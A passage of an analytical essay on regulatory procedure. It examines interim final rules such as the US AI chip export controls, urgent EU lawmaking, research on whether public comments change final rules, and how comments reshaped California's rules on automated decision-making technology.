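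The justices did not decide whether the departments had good cause in 2017. So an agency can fix the procedure for its final rule by taking comments on the interim one, but it still needs an exception for the interim rule itself. Opponents may not get a ruling on that exception before the final rule comes out. On 31 July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim rule extending deadlines for oil and gas producers to cut methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, arguing that there was no emergency. The agency published its final version on 3 December, and the court dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. In a parallel case on steel plants, the court heard the challenges to the interim and final rules together in May 2026.

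### The rule on AI chips and models

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the most ambitious AI rule that an American agency has issued without consulting first. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies got broad exceptions, restricted countries got almost nothing, and approved companies from the countries in between could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. These controls covered closed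 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally refuse a licence to export their weights.

The bureau did not need good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from section 553 and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. The bureau therefore asks for comments by choice, and an exporter cannot sue it under the Administrative Procedure Act for ignoring a good one. The exporter could still argue that the bureau had exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. The exemption is sensible, because a draft announcing a ban on selling chips to certain buyers would give those buyers two months to stock up.

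Chip makers, AI companies and EU officials had already objected to the plan in public, so the administration knew much of what it would have learned from a consultation. On 13 May 2025, two days before comments and compliance were due, the bureau's new leadership announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so both administrations made their decisions before the comment period ended. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, the bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with other countries. The official record shows 67 comments on the docket by the time of the announcement or shortly afterwards (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

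The rule remained on the books for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts had written earlier guidance into law. The bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which noted that the old rule had "never been enforced".

The new rule is narrower. It drops the worldwide licensing system and the control on model weights. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are likely to pass them on. American-owned companies there can qualify for an exemption. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American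 arms embargo. That limit equals roughly 760 advanced chips by the White House's 2025 conversion. The bureau kept two parts of the old rule, including its worldwide reach over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The department again took no comments first, citing the 2018 statute, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Fear of stockpiling is a fair reason for acting without notice on chip sales to the five countries, but it is less convincing for rented computing power, which customers can't store. The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had treated renting out computing power as outside its controls since 2009. The bureau had also promised a replacement rule in May 2025, so it had plenty of time to hold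 a sixty-day consultation on rented computing power.

Comments close on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider commenting on the computing limit and on how officials will add up linked data centres. But data centres that already serve these customers have only ninety days from 19 November to get a licence, so the bureau will have about four weeks after comments close to fix any mistake that affects them. The comments may also reach the wrong people, because the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

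Chip controls have worked this way since 2022. The bureau issued interim rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and two in January 2025. It said the last of these, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was partly a response to public requests. So outsiders can influence the next interim rule, even though companies never get a settled text.

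### Urgency in Brussels

In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. None of them had a full impact assessment or a public consultation. The Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The farm law took two months from proposal to adoption, and the Commission published the evidence behind it about seven months after that.

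The European Commission argued that its Better Regulation guidelines are a set of tools and not binding law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025). The Ombudsman answered that, under EU case law, an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes internal rules. The Commission had also claimed urgency in three cases, citing weak competitiveness in one, migration trends in another and farmers' protests in the third. The Ombudsman reasoned that if all of these count as urgent, anything does once the Commission's leadership decides that it is.

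In April 2026 the Commission listed four things it would look at when deciding whether a proposal is urgent:

- an actual or expected shock or crisis
- the likely consequences of not acting immediately
- legal deadlines
- a political context that creates a need for urgent action

An outsider could check a claim about a legal deadline, and could at least argue about a crisis or the harm from waiting. The last item could justify almost anything, including all three proposals that Anjinho criticised.

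Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 because the Commission had broadly agreed to the recommendations, but she was not satisfied with the details. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) calls the reference to political context too vague and warns that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. In urgent cases, the Commission plans to rely mainly on calls for evidence, which people answer before they know which option it prefers. It also promised to record its departments' requests to skip steps, but in the three cases the requests had come from its leadership. Anjinho will monitor how the Commission applies its revised guidelines.

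The Commission prepared its amendment to the AI Act in a similar way. It proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, six days before Anjinho's finding, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It had held a four-week call for evidence starting in mid-September, which also covered data, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks. It also drew on earlier consultations and targeted meetings, but did not run the usual twelve-week questionnaire on the amendment. It published a staff working document instead of carrying out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were targeted and technical.

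Postponing the duties on high-risk systems by more than a year is hard to describe as a technical change. The Commission had a legal deadline in August 2026 and would probably have missed it if it had begun a normal consultation in November. But it had known for some time that the standards were running late and could have started earlier. The Parliament and the Council also had time to correct the proposal, which legislators would not have with an American interim rule. The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final date as a backstop. The legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. Consulting on a draft might well have led the Commission to choose fixed dates too.

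### What skipping saved

The methane and steel rules show roughly how much time an agency gains by acting before it consults. The Environmental Protection Agency took four months to get from its interim rule on methane to the final one, and five months for steel. Had it consulted first and worked at the same speed, the rules would have taken effect that much later. The time saved matters more when officials are trying to postpone a deadline before it arrives than when companies need a year to comply anyway.

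Officials who act quickly can also make decisions they soon regret. In July 2025 the same agency issued an interim rule delaying emissions standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, because it thought companies could not meet the deadlines. In October it withdrew the delay after concluding that the companies faced no significant immediate difficulty. In November President Trump exempted the ovens for two years under a different law, calling the original timetable impossible. Hart-Curran and Kranz think ordinary consultation might have produced a single reasoned decision.

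Skipping consultation let the department issue its AI chip rule a week before a change of president, which a sixty-day comment period would have prevented. However, the rule was never applied to any shipment. The department gave companies 120 days to comply, twice the length of that comment period. If it had published a draft in the autumn of 2024, it could have taken comments and still issued the rule before the inauguration, though buyers would have had more warning.

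The American Action Forum, a think tank, found in 2020 that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had issued since the early 1990s. Some of those rules probably drew no serious objections and needed no second version. For the others, the agency saved time by never answering the comments, and objectors may wait indefinitely for a reply. A court-enforced deadline would help, but for export controls Congress would first have to restore a power it took from the courts in 2018.

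## Which comments change final rules

Agencies often change a draft rule after the comment period, and the changes often match what a commenter asked for, but the match alone does not show that the comment caused the change. Officials may have reconsidered on their own, the White House may have insisted, or the agency may have proposed more than it wanted so that it could give something up. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations for about thirty years, mostly with American data. They can now use language models to analyze tens of thousands of comments instead of one or two thousand, which has improved their counts of how often changes match comments but has helped less in determining why the rules changed.

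### Three ways to measure influence

Some researchers code comments by hand. They list what each comment asked for, then compare the draft with the final rule to see whether the agency did it. Others use software to find strings of words that appear in a comment and in the final rule but not in the draft, a method they call text reuse. Others count how often the agency cites a comment when it explains its decisions.

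Suppose an agency proposes that hospitals test their diagnostic software every three months, and three people comment. The final rule requires a test once a year, but adds that hospitals must include images from older scanners.

| Commenter | What really happened | Hand-coding | Text reuse | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Asked for yearly tests, which officials had already chosen to save money; the agency cited the comment in support | Success | No match | Success |
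| Radiologist | Suggested the older scanners; the agency adopted the idea in its own words and thanked "some commenters" | Success | No match | Not cited |
| Trade association | Argued that the agency had no authority; the agency quoted the argument and rejected it | Failure | Success | Success |

Only the radiologist's comment changed the rule. Researchers who measure influence by text reuse or citation miss the radiologist and credit the association. Those who hand-code the comments wrongly credit the vendor, and nobody could correct that mistake from the public record, because agencies do not publish when officials made up their minds.

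Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, and Tran and colleagues note that the comments agencies cite and then reject often come from well-resourced groups. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tested text-similarity software on Environmental Protection Agency rules. They checked its results by hand and found that it could not reliably tell an editorial correction from a change in what companies had to do. Replacing "may" with "must", for example, changes only one word but turns an option into a requirement.

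Even the estimated share of a draft rule that survives depends on the method. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* matches sentences by their structure, which can mistake a reworded duty for a deleted one. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a database of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies, puts the share at 57% of proposed provisions. Leahey's matching method probably explains part of the gap.

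### Business and everyone else

Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested for a "bias toward business" using more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. The sample was small, though, and consisted mainly of low-profile transport and labour rules that received few comments.

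*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), by Carpenter, Judge-Lord and their co-authors, used a far larger sample to test whether wealth matters among organisations of the same kind. It covers all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The researchers matched 52,672 of these to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up. Richer organisations were more likely to comment. About 12% of commercial banks commented, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. The non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, while those that did not averaged about $9 million.

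The researchers measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Wealthier banks and companies scored higher, but organisations with more members did not. Ten extra technical terms in a comment were associated with about one more shared word, and each legal citation with about fourteen more. Campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little of the difference.

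The researchers warn that the agency and the commenter may both have copied a phrase from elsewhere. Their count also includes the preamble, where an agency may repeat a commenter's words to reject them. But when they read the highest-scoring comments, they found that many had led to real changes. For example, the consumer group Occupy the SEC wanted limits on banks' investments to cover the investments of their top employees too, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed the rule as the group suggested.

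Findings about commenters' influence can depend on how it is measured. Carpenter and colleagues describe two earlier studies of the SEC. One found that the agency was more likely to cite organisations by name if they spent more on lobbying. The other looked for policy changes and found no link with an organisation's resources.

Two newer studies look at the SEC in more detail. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. They matched each answer in a letter to the SEC's question, which gave about 395,000 positions, and compared these with the draft and the outcome. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was than the average letter writer to agree with the SEC.

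| | Draft text | Provisions later adopted | Provisions later dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | +7.9 | +1.2 | −8.8 |
| Small investors | −7.1 | slightly negative | about +7 |

Companies had their clearest advantage before anyone had commented. Small investors seemed mostly to influence which provisions the SEC dropped, perhaps because dropping a provision is legally safer than rewriting it. Downing and colleagues stress that they measured agreement, which could have causes other than the letters.

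Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Comments that Count*, studied 6,621 letters on 25 SEC rules about corporate governance, such as how soon executives may sell shares under a new trading plan. They identified 49 substantial changes between the drafts and the final rules. For each change, they checked which letters the SEC cited in its explanation and whether the change went the way each letter's writer wanted. A letter's score was the number of changes in its favour minus the number against. Listed companies' letters scored 0.35 higher than academics' letters, a large gap given the average score of 0.04, and the SEC cited them about 69% more often.

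About 96% of the companies' letters favoured managers over shareholders, and investors seem to have reacted to this. When the SEC cited a company's letter to explain a change that favoured managers, that company's shares fell by about 0.7% over the three days around the final rule, after adjusting for market movements. Shares in companies whose letters had no such success rose by about the same amount.

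The scores may exaggerate the companies' influence. Of the 49 changes, 28 favoured managers and 13 favoured shareholders, so a letter on the managers' side would tend to score well whenever the SEC cited it, even if the SEC had already planned the change.

Researchers also disagree about why well-resourced commenters do better. Carpenter and colleagues think money buys expertise, in which case free legal and technical help for poorer groups would narrow the gap. Du and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of each letter and found that the grade made no difference once they controlled for who wrote it. They suggest the SEC gives more weight to people who could sue it. If they are right, a publicly funded advocate would need money for lawsuits as well as for engineers. But their data can hardly separate quality from identity, because individuals' letters averaged 3.4 out of 10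 and law firms' averaged 8.2, so there were probably few excellent letters from individuals to compare with the lawyers'.

Companies can also seek changes after the comment period, while the White House reviews the final text. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

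### Requests that agencies accept

*When Will They Listen?*, by Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University, covers 708 issues that commenters raised on 12 American rules with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made changes in response to 42% of them. They agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the wording, but only 38% of requests to change the substance. They accepted 29% of economic arguments and 14% of legal ones. It made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue. Agencies turned down most requests for stricter rules and most requests for looser ones.

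Clarifications can matter a great deal. For example, the health department's definition of "patient care decision support tools" determined which hospital software its 2024 rule covered.

Legal objections drew the longest replies even though they rarely succeeded. Carpenter and colleagues found fourteen shared words for each legal citation, but this may partly reflect the length of the replies rather than the commenters' influence, because a long reply gives an agency more room to repeat a commenter's phrases while disagreeing.

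Spangher and colleagues found lower rates of agreement across a much wider range of rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed in part with 11%, and disagreed with 35%. They only acknowledged most of the rest or replied to them unclearly. Agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments on provisions they revised and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. A language model made these judgements, and people who checked a sample confirmed 80% of the cases of borrowed wording. The borrowing rates don't apply to comments in general, because agencies left about half of all proposed provisions unchanged.

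Offering replacement wording seems to help a comment change the final rule. In the Dodd-Frank study, a law firm wrote the highest-scoring comment for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several other organisations. The comment included a marked-up copy of the SEC's draft, and the SEC adopted several of the edits.

Simply stating support or opposition has less effect. In Fan and Yao's sample, the EPA revised 62% of the duties that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some duties had both opponents and supporters, but the EPA does not appear to have decided by counting votes.

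Hiring former officials doesn't seem to help either, at least at this stage. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door* (2024), Dwidar and Thomas expected groups with ex-officials among their lobbyists to do better, because ex-officials know how agencies work and whom to call. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare about 2,000 comments from 2000 to 2016 with the final rules, and found no connection between having such lobbyists and text reuse. This method would miss an ex-official who persuaded old colleagues by telephone before the draft came out, so the study is better evidence about written comments than about the revolving door as a whole.

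### Mass comment campaigns

Campaigns produce most of the comments that American agencies receive. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments in DOCKET, including about 25 million on its 2017 proposal to loosen the rules on internet providers.

*Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether mass comment campaigns influence final rules. It examined about 1,000 campaigns on 21 EPA proposals and found that they had little measurable influence. The SEC's governance rules show a similar pattern. They drew more than 400,000 form letters, nearly 98% of which favoured shareholders, but the SEC moved towards managers about twice as often as towards shareholders.

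*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a huge gap between individuals, who tend to send mass comments with little new information, and organised groups. But according to research by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, organisations that run mass-comment campaigns also tend to send technical comments on the same rules. If a charity gathers 50,000 signatures and its engineers write a twenty-page analysis that the agency accepts, a researcher who studies only the signatures will conclude that the charity failed to influence the rule.

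Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* finds that less wealthy public interest groups organise most campaigns, usually to draw wider attention to a dispute they would lose in private. The *Conclusion* to the same work argues that campaigns are most likely to succeed indirectly, by bringing in members of Congress, because coalitions with more of them on their side win more often. Legislators may, however, join in for reasons of their own, such as press coverage. Susan Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), based on 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, though attention from the president did not.

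Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that tribal governments and community groups in polluted areas were among the least likely to get the changes they asked for.

Chatbots make it easier to write many different letters, but those letters may not be useful. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on 558 federal proposals. Only 18% to 30% of the points the models made matched a point from a real commenter. About 5% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed a proposal, compared with 30% of people's, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, compared with 6%. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better on technical points, but they would still need to be told, for example, what a nurse learned from watching a diagnostic program fail.

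### Why European business seems to lose

Studies of the EU find less of a business advantage. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) used text analysis to compare consultation responses with the European Commission's proposals on 56 issues. Companies did not do systematically better than other groups. A group's success depended on the combined strength of everyone on its side, including the information they supplied, the citizens they represented and their economic power. A small charity could therefore win if powerful groups wanted the same thing.

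In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business did worse than citizen groups. They reason that the Commission usually proposes new regulation and the European Parliament often sympathises with citizen groups, so companies have to defend the existing law against both. Companies did better on proposals that caused little conflict.

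American and European researchers partly measure different things. Suppose no law covers hiring software, the Commission proposes ten duties for its makers, and the final law contains seven. Dür and colleagues compare the final law with the existing law, so they would say a company that wanted no duties lost, because it now has seven. American researchers usually compare the final law with the draft, so they would say the same company won, because three duties were removed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the company may be quite pleased with seven duties if it expected ten.

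The institutions also differ. In the EU study, the Parliament and national ministers had also rewritten the texts, so success or failure there is weak evidence of the consultation's effect. Since the Commission holds its main consultation before drafting a legal text, there is often no published draft to measure changes against.

### Comments on AI rules

Very few studies test whether comments changed a rule on AI. Tran and colleagues counted evidence but could not test its influence. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues studied what companies and other groups wanted from EU regulation of AI, but not which of them got it.

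*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) comes closest to showing whether public comments change AI policy. It compares three consultations, which drew 326 comments in the United States, 510 in Australia and 73 in Colombia. It examines who responded, how the governments publicised the calls, and whether officials showed that they had used the answers. It concludes that officials did not appear responsive and that public comment got lost on the way to policy.

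That judgement is about whether governments replied, so it would miss any influence that officials did not acknowledge. The American consultation concerned AI models whose weights anyone can download. Anonymous commenters strongly supported such models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. Hand-coding would count this as a success for those commenters, whether or not their letters influenced the decision. None of the three consultations was about a binding draft, so there was no rule text to compare.

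Until more AI rules are finished, the best evidence comes from individual cases, such as those in California and New York City, where the drafts and the final texts are both public. The general studies are a reasonable but imperfect guide. Financial regulators have dealt with banks for decades and employ people who can check a bank's figures, but an agency new to AI may depend more on what companies tell it. That would make good technical comments more influential and bad ones harder to spot.

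### What happens before the draft

Every study that compares a draft with a final rule has a selection problem, because the agency chooses the draft and can anticipate the comments. Suppose officials want hospitals to test diagnostic software every six months, but propose a yearly test because they expect vendors to sue. Vendors write in to support the proposal, and the agency adopts it unchanged. A researcher would find that the vendors had no influence, although the agency had already halved the number of tests to avoid a lawsuit from them.

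An agency might instead want the same six-month test but propose a monthly one, then "give way" to six months when vendors protest. A researcher would credit the vendors with cutting the tests from twelve a year to two, although the agency got what it wanted. Stuart Shapiro raised this possibility in 2007 and called it over-proposing. It would let an agency look responsive while giving up little. *Feasibility and Feedback*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, models how agencies choose the content of a draft and the length of the comment period when they expect such reactions.

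Du and colleagues reject this explanation, which they call "regulatory theater", for the SEC's governance rules. They argue that if investors had expected the SEC to soften its drafts whatever the letters said, share prices would not have moved when the final rules appeared. But price movements reflect only what investors expected. The SEC could have made a draft stricter than it intended the final rule to be without investors knowing by how much, and its retreat would still have surprised them. The better argument is that this tactic is risky, because an agency has to defend the final rule in court and a draft it never meant to adopt gives challengers more to work with, including the agency's own reasons for the stricter version.

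The evidence that companies influence drafts before publication is stronger. In Downing and colleagues' data, companies agreed with 64% of the SEC's draft positions and small investors with 39%. Companies that had met SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely than others to agree with the draft. Meetings accompanied 15% of companies' answers and 1% of small investors'. Companies may seek meetings on subjects where officials are already sympathetic, so this doesn't prove that the meetings changed the drafts. But it suggests that studies confined to the comment period understate companies' influence.

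Fan and Yao's results suggest that agencies also revise drafts for reasons unrelated to comments. Across the EPA rules they studied, most of the revised duties had drawn no comments. Duties that five or more commenters had discussed changed more often (69%) than the others (52%). Within individual rules, however, the difference was too uncertain to rely on, so the overall gap may only mean that controversial rules attract both more comments and more revisions. The sample also leaned towards high-profile rules, and the software processed only some of the attached documents, where organisations often put their detailed requests.

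Internal drafts would help distinguish between these explanations by showing what officials wanted before they met anyone and what they had changed before the comments arrived, but agencies seldom publish them. A dated log of meetings held before the published draft would be an easier substitute to provide. Some reformers already want such a log to expose lobbying.

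## How comments changed two American rules on automated decisions

California and New York City have each finished a rule on software that makes decisions about people. Officials in both places published a draft, revised it after comments, took comments again and issued a final text, so anyone can compare what commenters asked for with what they got. In both cases the hardest question was how much human involvement in a decision should exempt the software from the rule.

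### California's rulemaking

In November 2020 Californians voted for Proposition 24, which amended the state's consumer privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The measure required the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn how businesses use automated decision-making technology on them and to opt out of it. That work began in 2021, according to the news site StateScoop. The agency accepted preliminary comments until 27 March 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank.

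The agency published its formal draft on 22 November 2024. The package also included rules on cybersecurity audits and on risk assessments, in which a business weighs the dangers to privacy before using personal information in certain ways. The agency extended the planned 45-day comment period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It published a revised draft on 9 May, took comments until 2 June and adopted the rules on 24 July. The formal comment periods made up less than four months of a process that lasted about four years. Another state office approved the rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

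### What changed between the draft and the final text

The November draft covered any technology that processes personal information to make a decision, replace a human decision or "substantially facilitate" one. Software substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor, such as a score that a manager relied on heavily. The final text covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, which means a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

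The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted an even narrower test. In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), its comment on the draft, it argued that a decision is not automated if a person can overturn it. The table applies the three versions to a company that uses software to score job applicants.

| How the company uses the score | November 2024 draft | Chamber's version | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
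| The software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter could overrule the software but approves every result unread | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads the whole application but gives the score the most weight | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The third case is probably the most common in large companies, so moving it out of the rule mattered more than any other change.

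The duties to notify people and let them opt out apply only to "significant decisions", and the agency narrowed that category too. It kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services. Decisions about assigning work now count only when they affect employees, which excludes independent contractors such as delivery-app drivers.

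The agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence". In the second round, a commenter feared that companies would call their software AI to escape the rules. The agency replied in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers the second-round comments, that its definition of automated decision-making technology includes software that uses AI. The deletion therefore changed little for a hospital or bank that uses AI to make decisions, but it mattered more to companies that build AI models, because the draft had required risk assessments for some kinds of AI training.

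"Behavioral advertising" was also dropped. The draft had used the term for any advertising based on a person's past activity, including activity on the advertiser's own website, so a supermarket's customers could have opted out of pet food offers based on what they had bought there. The privacy law itself still lets Californians opt out of advertising that tracks them from one company's site to another's.

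These deletions, together with the narrower definition, changed when a business has to carry out a risk assessment.

| Activity | November 2024 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software is at least a key factor in a significant decision | Software makes a significant decision without human involvement |
| Watching job applicants, workers and students | Profiling them through systematic observation | Using software to draw inferences from the observation, for example about their performance or health |
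| Watching places | Profiling people in any publicly accessible place | Drawing inferences about people from their presence in sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship |
| Advertising | Profiling people for behavioral advertising | No longer a trigger by itself |
| Training software on personal information | The software is capable of certain uses, including making deepfakes or running large language models | The business intends the software for certain high-risk uses, such as recognising faces |

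The draft would also have barred businesses from uses whose privacy risks outweighed their benefits. The final text only describes restricting such uses as the goal of a risk assessment. Businesses no longer have to send the agency a shortened copy of each assessment, although the agency can demand the full report.

The agency's estimate of what the whole package would cost businesses over ten years fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The rules on automated decisions account for only 9% of the new total, about $448 million, and cybersecurity audits account for 71%, so the fall does not show how much the rules on automated decisions shrank. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that simpler requirements should cut the hours needed for an audit by 25%, and that phasing audits in would spread out the cost. Part of the fall, however, comes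 from correcting an earlier assumption, not from changing the rules. The agency had assumed that only businesses already using a recognised security framework would need 30% fewer hours, but it now applied that saving to every business because existing law already requires reasonable security. It gives no separate figure for the effect of this correction.

The agency estimated that 5,233 businesses, 10% of those under the privacy law, would have to comply with the rules on automated decisions, and that each would spend about $86,000 over ten years. The estimated benefits of the whole package rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the agency had loosened the requirements, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefit figures. They count only losses that businesses would avoid through better security, so they don't show whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their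 cost.

### Whose requests the agency met

The Chamber of Commerce got much of what it had asked for in February.

| Chamber's request | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Remove every reference to AI | Removed |
| Remove behavioral advertising | Removed |
| Cover only decisions made without human involvement | Largely accepted, but a person who merely approves the output does not count |
| Remove the duties on training software | Removed from the notice and opt-out rules, narrowed for risk assessments |
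| Drop the notice telling people that software had made a decision against them | Dropped |
| Drop the notice telling people beforehand that a business will use such software | Kept, but a business can combine it with its existing privacy notice |
| Allow 24 months to comply | About 15 months from approval |

Unions and consumer groups did much worse. In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025), about forty unions, advocacy groups and research centres complained that the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in their January letter. They objected most to the new definition. They thought an employer could exempt itself by deciding that its software did not replace a human decision, and nobody could challenge that judgement because the employer would not have to tell anyone about the software. They also gave the example of a fast-food worker fired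 by an algorithm, who may not know to ask how the decision was made unless notified afterwards.

The agency accepted some smaller requests that help individuals. Businesses must now explain how they will make the decision about someone who opts out, as commenters suggested. The list of sensitive places also draws on public comments.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April 2025. According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*, he warned of "significant unintended consequences" and substantial costs, and urged the agency to meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The last point was close to the Chamber's main argument, that the agency was using a privacy law to regulate AI.

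### Comments or political pressure

The governor's letter came too late to have started the retreat. On 4 April, nearly three weeks earlier, the board had told staff to revise the draft in response to public comments, as MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025) reported at the time. On 16 April the privacy group EPIC (2025) complained that the board had weakened the rules under intense lobbying. But Newsom wrote that his office had been raising its concerns with the agency's staff "over the last year". Those conversations began before most of the formal comments arrived, and the public has no full record of them.

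Some of the political pressure came as comments. On 19 February, 18 California legislators wrote in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025) that the agency had no authority over AI and should scale the rules back. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, later confirmed that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). A researcher coding the comments by hand would probably count the Chamber and the legislators as separate voices making the same request.

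Board members had doubts before the formal comment period opened. On 8 November 2024 Alastair Mactaggart, who had helped to write Proposition 24, told the board that stopping companies from advertising to their own customers "was never, and is not the intention of the bill". The Chamber quoted this remark in its comment. It was supporting an objection that a board member already held, though its legal arguments may have helped to persuade the others.

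The board also had reason to fear lawsuits. Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025) reported that business groups threatened legal action at the February hearing. At the April meeting, Mactaggart worried that companies would sue to overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. Such a lawsuit might use arguments from the Chamber's comment, such as the claims that the rules went beyond the privacy law and forced companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment.

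The agency's stated reasons help show which changes came from the comments. Some almost certainly did, because they respond to a specific point that officials had apparently missed. Commenters explained that an employer might handle sensitive information only to accommodate a worker's disability, as the law requires, so the agency exempted that use from risk assessments. Other commenters had read the audit rule as requiring auditors to assess every security measure on a list, including those irrelevant to the business, so the agency reworded it.

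The agency's main reason for most of the large cuts was "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase that appears in some form dozens of times in the final statement. The phrase describes what a change does, but doesn't explain why the agency now valued simplicity more than protections it had considered necessary in November. The agency gave a better reason for the new definition, saying that commenters wanted it to match the approach of other jurisdictions. CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) added Colorado's privacy rules to the documents the agency relied on. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, another of the agency's models, had applied since 2018, so officials could have followed it in the first draft.

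The comments, the lobbying, the governor and the risk of a lawsuit all pushed the agency in the same direction, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to the large cuts. Most likely, the comments gave a hesitant board legal and practical grounds for a retreat that was already politically attractive.

### The second round

In published comments on the revised draft of May 2025 (CPPA, 2025), the Business Software Alliance welcomed many of the changes and asked for further ones, while the labour and consumer coalition asked the board to reconsider. The agency decided that no further substantive changes were needed and adopted nearly the same text. However, after business comments, it clarified that profiling counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.

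The board had little time left because it had to finish within a year of the November notice or start again, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Further substantive changes would also have required another round of comments. A group that disliked the revision therefore had much less chance of changing it than the Chamber had of changing the original.

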